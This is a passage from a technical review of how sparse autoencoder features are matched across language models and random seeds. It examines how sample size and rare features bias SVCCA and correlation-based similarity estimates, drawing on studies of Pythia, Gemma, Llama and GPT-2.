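This estimate could be too optimistic, because accidental matches tend to pair features with similar firing rates. If the decoder directions of rare features differ from those of common features in both models, SVCCA could be above zero even if every pair were wrong. Random pairing across the whole dictionary removes this effect from the baseline, so random pairing among features with similar firing rates would be a fairer comparison.

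A high average correlation does not guarantee a high SVCCA. The team notes that a set of pairs with a mean correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how many accidental pairs pass the filters. They trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights in all but its embedding layer and compared them with SAEs for the trained model, using 40,000 tokens. Only about 1 percent of the pairs remained, and the similarity scores were very low. This suggests that few pairs pass because of accidents or shared information about tokens. The team trained these SAEs itself on relatively little text. With such SAEs, even comparisons between trained models kept only 2 to 4 percent of pairs, so that range is a better baseline than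 the usual 20 percent. Accidental and trivial matches could therefore make up a substantial part of the pairs kept in those comparisons.

The short samples also limited which concepts the team could study. They grouped features by related words and compared each group separately. The emotion group for the Pythia models contained 24 feature pairs and had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Only 13 of the 49 words on its search list appeared among the features' strongest tokens. These included "love", "pain" and "free", and not "mirth", "woe" or "scorn". Rare words are often missing from 30,000 tokens, but "hope" and "fear" did not appear among the strongest tokens either, so sample length is probably not the only reason for the gaps.

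### The rerun on 90,000 tokens

Lan and colleagues repeated the Pythia comparison on 90,000 tokens to test whether sample size mattered. The SVCCA scores were similar, except for an outlier at layer 3 that they attribute to possible matching errors. They conclude that the method does not depend heavily on the number of tokens.

Tripling the sample is a weak test for rare features. For a feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, it raises the expected number of firings from 0.3 to 0.9 and the chance of exactly one firing from 22 to 37 percent. Some features that had fired once fire again, while others that had been silent fire for the first time. If firing rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, about 10 percent of features fire exactly once at either sample size.

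Under the same assumption, the expected number of pairs that correlate perfectly by chance for two layers falls from about 400 to about 120. But each SVCCA score covers thousands of pairs. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 8,170 pairs remained before the one-to-one filter. Correcting 280 of them, the difference between the two estimates, would change the score by only a few hundredths, so we would expect similar scores whether or not the short sample contained hundreds of false pairs.

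The rerun supports the claim that the paired features, as a group, match about equally well when more text is used, but it does not show that the individual pairs stay the same. Counting how many features have the same best match in both samples, separately for each range of firing counts, would test that. The rerun also gives only many-to-one scores, while the main results use one-to-one pairs, and it does not cover the Llama models, which had the shortest sample.

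The team also suggests that more data might improve individual matches. In a short sample, a feature for names and a feature for food could both fire on an exclamation mark because the mark follows a name in one text and a food word in another. With more varied text, each feature would have more chances to fire on its own subject.

### Later work on Gemma

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Semantic Convergence* to compare Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. The highest SVCCA was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Mean activation correlations reached 0.70 before the researchers filtered out non-concept features and 0.74 afterwards. They do not report the number of tokens or the size of the dictionaries, so readers cannot calculate how many times a feature with a given firing rate would have fired.

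They found no significant change when they replaced Pearson correlation with cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, and concluded that the choice of measure does not affect accuracy. But Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are almost identical for rare features, so both can find the same accidental match, and their agreement does not make a match more credible.

Activation correlations were highest between the two models' early layers and between their late layers, while SVCCA was highest in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues likewise found that early layers have simpler features and higher best-match scores. A layer may therefore have a high average correlation because it has many token detectors, even if the two models' feature spaces are not especially similar there.

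### Shared dictionaries

Two papers from 2026 train one dictionary for several models, so they don't need to search for matching features. Feature 512, for example, is the same dictionary entry in every model, and the question is whether it behaves the same way in each.

Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). With 128 features active at each position, the average feature fires about 390 times in 100,000 positions. They also trained separate SAEs and matched their features in the usual way, requiring both features in a pair to fire at least 10 times. The median best match was 0.45 across models and 0.77 between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds.

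The 0.45 figure is much lower than the 0.681 for Pythia and Mamba, but low firing counts are only one possible reason. Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and training data, and the search covered all of Mamba's layers, whereas Ognev and colleagues compared one layer per model across four model families with different tokenizers. Low counts should have little effect on their median, though individual estimates near the minimum firing count are imprecise. With 10 firings and a true share of 0.8, the standard error is 0.13.

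In the shared dictionary, the median correlation was 0.79 over 300,000 positions when each model selected its own active features, and 0.90 when the models selected them jointly. Joint selection makes features fire at the same positions by design, so it can hide disagreement between the models. For SPARC, an earlier shared-dictionary method, the median was zero when each model selected its own features and 0.94 with joint selection.

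Training also contributes to the agreement. In a smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another's features, and the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

About 3 percent of the shared features had correlations near zero when the models selected alone. These features fired a median of 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 times for features with correlations above 0.5. If firings are independent, 76 of them give a standard error of at most 0.06 for the share of firings in common, so a shortage of firings probably does not explain the low correlation of a typical feature in this group. The paper also gives examples of rare features that agreed very well. They fired 20 to 99 times in 100,000 positions and had the same 15 strongest positions in all four models. The team selected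 these examples for their agreement, so they do not show how common such features are.

Kim and colleagues report an average Jaccard index of about 0.6. They compare whole sets of active features at each text position, so low firing counts hardly affect this average. Their chance level of about 0.001 is probably too low because it assumes that all features are equally likely to be active. If five features were active at every position, two unrelated positions would have an index of at least 0.08, which is still far below 0.6. But with 32 of 32,768 features active at each of 4,096 positions, the average feature fires only four times, so the same data are not enough to reliably identify which individual features the models share.

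### Expected firings in each study

The table shows the expected number of firings in each sample for a feature at each of three firing rates. The last column gives the lowest rate at which a feature is expected to fire at least 64 times, the target from the earlier example. The table leaves out Gurnee and colleagues because they studied neurons, and Son and colleagues because they do not state their sample.

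| Study | Tokens or positions | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Lowest rate for 64 firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 41 million | 41,000 | 4,100 | 410 | 1 in 640,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 in 15,600 |
| Ognev and colleagues, shared dictionary | 300,000 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Ognev and colleagues, separate SAEs | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 in 1,600 |
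| Lan and colleagues, Pythia rerun | 90,000 | 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Lan and colleagues, Pythia | 30,000 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 in 470 |
| Lan and colleagues, Gemma | 22,500 | 23 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 1 in 350 |
| Lan and colleagues, Llama | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 160 |
| Kim and colleagues | 4,096 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1 in 64 |

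## Whether rare features are really shared less often

Suppose a comparison of two models finds matches for 60 percent of the first model's common features and 30 percent of its rare ones. The models may share a smaller fraction of their rare features, or they may share the same fraction but the sample contains too few firings to show it. Small counts make real counterparts look like different features, though they also create false perfect matches.

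Suppose two features have a true phi of 0.8 and each is expected to fire once in the sample. Among samples in which the first feature fires, the measured phi falls below the threshold of 0.7 in about 17 percent, and the two features never fire together in 13 percent. A pair with a true phi of 0.5, which should fail the threshold, passes it 47 percent of the time. With 100 expected firings, each error occurs in well under 1 percent of samples. The match rate of rare features can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how many real counterparts lie above the threshold and how many unrelated candidates the search covers.

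### The Expander SAE study

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tried to measure how much of an apparent difference between dictionaries comes from rarity. An Expander SAE saves storage by giving each decoder column only *d* nonzero weights, at random positions fixed before training. The paper compared Expander SAEs with ordinary, dense SAEs, which had 512 weights per column. Both types were trained on the same layer of Pythia-70M and had 4,096 features, with 64 active on each token.

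To see whether the two types learn the same features, Mendoza-Smith recorded firings on 128,000 held-out tokens and computed the Jaccard index between Expander and dense features. An Expander feature counted as novel if its index with the best-matching dense feature was below 0.1. Since rare features might fall below 0.1 just because they are rare, Mendoza-Smith also drew 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each as large as the feature's firing count, and checked how often these sets counted as novel.

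| Compared with a dense SAE | Share of features that are novel | Share of random sets that are novel |
|---|---|---|
| Expander SAE, *d* = 7 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Expander SAE, *d* = 200 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Dense SAE from another seed | 0.68 | – |

At *d* = 7, the Expander SAE differed from a dense SAE more than two dense SAEs differed from each other. At *d* = 200, it differed slightly less. At *d* = 512, where no weights are missing, only 5.8 percent of features were novel. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.68 for two dense SAEs with different seeds, unless the SAEs in the 5.8 percent comparison started from the same weights.

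In the five dictionaries with *d* between 7 and 200, novel features had median firing rates of 0.8 to 1.0 percent. Features with a best match above 0.5, which the study calls shared, had medians of at least 2.5 percent. Each dictionary had only 20 to 57 shared features, and in one their median was 32.5 percent, so the exact figures for this group are unreliable. Novel features made up 60 to 84 percent of these dictionaries. Since the average feature fires on 1.6 percent of tokens, their rates are ordinary, and the few shared features fire unusually often.

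Mendoza-Smith concludes that rarity inflates the novel share, but the baseline supports only a narrower conclusion. Two independent features that each fire on 0.8 percent of tokens have an expected Jaccard index of 0.004, and at 2.5 percent it is 0.013. Both values are so far below 0.1 that random sets are almost always novel at either rate, so the baseline cannot explain why novel features fire less often than shared ones. It measures only the overlap that firing counts alone would produce. At *d* = 200, 40 percent of the features reached an index of 0.1 and practically none of the random sets did, so most of those features' overlap is not a by-product of the counts.

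The baseline cannot show how often the method misses a real counterpart, because random sets have none. One could estimate this by taking well-matched common features, discarding tokens until only a few firings remain, and matching them again. In this sample, the limited number of firings would have little effect on a typical novel feature. At a rate of 0.8 percent, it fires about 1,000 times, so the standard error for the share of firings in common is at most 0.016. The ceiling on the Jaccard index is a more likely source of missed relations. If a feature fires only where a dense feature fires, but less than a tenth as often, their index is below 0.1 and the feature counts as novel.

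Random sets also lack the bursts of real features. Suppose the sample consists of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and two unrelated features each fire on 80 percent of the tokens in 10 random sequences, for a rate of 0.8 percent. If they share three sequences, their index is about 0.14. Only 1 pair in 12,000 would overlap this much, but if all 4,096 dense features behaved this way, there would be a 29 percent chance that at least one overlapped this much with a given unrelated Expander feature. If the features fired on random tokens instead, the chance would be practically zero. Reassigning whole sequences at random would preserve the bursts and give a fairer baseline.

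### Comparing decoder weights

When two SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, their decoder directions lie in the same space, so researchers can match features by the cosine similarity of these directions without running any text. Sampling error still affects the training data, but much less. A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens fires about 5,000 times in 500 million training tokens, compared with 0.3 times on average in a comparison sample of 30,000.

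Comparing decoder weights would have been misleading for the Expander SAEs, because a column with 7 nonzero weights can have a cosine similarity of at most √(7/512), or about 0.12, with a column that spreads its weight evenly over 512 dimensions. The comparison works for ordinary SAEs. Since the underlying model is the same, any feature that fails to recur does so because of how the SAEs were trained, not because the models differ.

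In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026), Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired features across SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The similarity requirement matters because agreement between the two pairings shows only that the partner is the best one available, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

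By this rule, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features, and two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their roughly 131,000. Even among nine Pythia-160M SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where the feature fired. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words.

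Paulo and Belrose also counted how often each feature fired over 10 million tokens. The most frequent features tended to have a counterpart in all eight other SAEs, and the least frequent had none. In between, many features without counterparts fired more often than features with counterparts in all eight.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found a clearer trend. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations. They then paired features across two seeds with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the pairs' decoder similarities by firing rate. The last column below adds the expected number of firings in 30,000 tokens.

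| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean decoder similarity | Expected firings in 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | under 0.1 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.1–1.6 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 1.6–36 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 36–800 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 | 800–18,000 |

Rare features recur less reliably even when the comparison doesn't depend on sample size, but the decline is gradual. Features that fire 2.4 to 54 times per million tokens still have a mean similarity of 0.74, although most of them would fire at most once in 30,000 tokens. If an activation comparison on a sample that small found hardly any matches for these features, most of the shortfall would probably be due to the sample size.

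The true trend may be weaker than it appears in the table. Song and colleagues define a pair's firing rate as the lower of its two features' rates. Features without a real counterpart are paired with an unrelated leftover feature, and the lower of two unrelated rates tends to be low. For example, a feature that fires 500 times per million tokens would fall in the lowest band if its partner fired only once. Paulo and Belrose used the firing rate from only one SAE, which may partly explain why the relation they found is less steady.

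The two studies also disagree about which SAEs are most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs than with TopK. Song and colleagues reported a mean similarity of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU. Their ReLU dictionary contained many features that almost never fired and contributed very little to the mean, so the ranking depends partly on how a study treats the rarest features.

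### How much firing rate explains

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature reappears under a new seed. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it did so in at most 5 percent. Unstable features fired less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Even at the lower rate, a feature would fire about 54 times in 30,000 tokens, so features can be unstable without being rare enough to cause serious measurement problems.

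Lim and colleagues measured how well a feature's firing rate predicts its stability across three seeds. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M with 64 active features per token, a random stable feature had a 0.61 probability of firing more often than a random unstable one, where 0.5 would mean no relation. The probability was 0.49 for GPT-2 small. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary was a much better predictor, with a corresponding probability of 0.82 for Pythia-70M, and adding firing rate hardly improved the prediction. To their surprise, features that were more similar to their neighbours were more stable.

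These results provide little evidence about features that fire on 1 in 100,000 tokens. The study required at least 100 firings, which excludes any feature that fires on fewer than about 1 in 13,000 tokens, and the average feature in these dictionaries fires on 1 in 128. The results do show that decoder matches and activation matches agree when there are enough firings. Stable features had a median Pearson correlation of 0.90 with their decoder matches, while random features with similar firing rates had a median of at most 0.03.

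Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable features together span nearly the same subspace in every SAE. The SAEs seem to represent the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. An individual feature's best match in another SAE can therefore be poor even though neither SAE lacks the information. In a synthetic model with known features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

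Unstable features also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their lower activity, and this still harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of 39 percent of the unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11 percent for the stable ones. A low match rate among rare features may therefore come largely from features for word fragments, rather than from two models learning different rare concepts.

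### Why training loses rare features

SAE training minimises an error averaged over tokens. If feature *i* fires at rate *p*<sub>i</sub> and reduces the squared error by *g*<sub>i</sub> on average when it fires, including it in the dictionary reduces the average error by about

$$\Delta_i = p_i\,g_i$$

A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens has to help 100 times as much per firing as one that fires on 1 in 1,000 to be equally worth including in the dictionary. It also receives fewer updates. Song and colleagues trained for about 244,000 steps of 2,048 tokens each, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would have occurred in only about 500 of those steps.

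They studied the competition for places on synthetic data with 800 known features in 10 equal groups, using an SAE with room for only 80. The most common group occurred ten times as often as the rarest. The number of SAE features that a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 SAE features for its 80 true ones, and the rarest gets fewer than 2. If two seeds each picked 2 of the 80 rare features at random, a rare feature in one SAE would have a 1 in 40 chance of appearing in the other, even though both SAEs were trained on a model that represents all 80.

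Having more SAE features than true features also causes instability. With 160 SAE features for 80 equally common true ones, the mean similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 between seeds. Several SAE features were versions of the same true feature, and those versions differed between seeds. This could explain why Paulo and Belrose found fairly frequent features without counterparts.

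In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), setting the number of active features per token too low also made SAEs mix correlated features, which damaged the most frequent ones in particular. In one of these experiments, which had 50 features, even the rarest fired on 5 percent of samples, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on rare features. But it does mean that a frequent feature without a match is not necessarily evidence of a difference between models.

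Overlap between seeds also generally grew with more training, both in Paulo and Belrose's experiments and in those of Lim and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens. Mendoza-Smith used only 200,000 distinct tokens, which may be why two dense SAEs in the Expander study had so little in common.

### Why decoder weights cannot settle it across models

Decoder directions from two models are not directly comparable. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M has 768, so the cosine similarity between their directions is undefined. Separately trained models need not use the same axes even if their dimensions are equal. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which leaves all the angles within it unchanged, no feature had a match above 0.7 in the other dictionary.

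A researcher could first fit a linear map from one activation space to the other, but fitting it requires running both models on the same text, so the result would again depend on the token sample. The fit also depends mostly on directions that vary on many tokens, so it could be accurate on average and still map the directions of rare features incorrectly.

Seed comparisons are better used as a control. For example, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 0.806 between SAE seeds, which limits how much of the lower score for Mamba can be attributed to the architecture. Splitting both the seed comparison and the model comparison by firing count would extend this control to rare features. If 40 percent of the features that fire 5 to 10 times have a match in another SAE for the same model, and 38 percent have one in the other model, there is little sign that the models differ on those features.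 Both comparisons would use the same tokens and face similar counting errors, but the control works only if the SAEs are about equally good and the searches for matches are equally large.

### Testing the method on known features

With synthetic data, a researcher can decide in advance which features two models share. *SynthSAEBench* provides most of the tools. Its standard model has 16,384 features with known directions in 768 dimensions, and it records which features fire on each sample. One could build two such models with different directions, make half of the features in every firing-rate band common to both, and let the common ones fire on the same samples. Three comparisons would then separate the sources of error:

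1. Correlate the true feature activations on a short sample. No SAE is involved, so any false or missed match comes from the sample.
2. Train an SAE on each model and correlate their features on a very long sample. Firings are plentiful, so a low match rate among rare features comes from training.
3. Correlate the SAE features on a short sample, as most published studies do, and see how far the match rate in each band is from the true 50 percent.

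Repeating the experiment with fewer shared features in the rare bands would show whether the method can detect a real decline.

The standard settings would need two changes. First, the firing rates would need to be lower. The rarest feature fires on 5 in 10,000 samples, or about 11 times in 22,500, so almost no feature would fire exactly once. The generator produces about 300,000 samples per second, so it would take less than four minutes to produce enough for 64 expected firings of a one-in-a-million feature. Second, the samples are independent of one another, which rules out bursts and repeated text. Adding bursts would require a new component that groups samples into documents.

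Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *SynthSAEBench* notes that very rare features are difficult to learn, but it reports recovery as an average over features and evaluates SAEs on one synthetic model at a time. The closest work on SAE training is by Song and colleagues, who found that common features were recovered better than rare ones. However, they compared weights and did not test how activation correlations behave on short samples. Existing work therefore supports the claim that SAEs learn rare features less reliably, but the size of any further decline between different models has not been measured.
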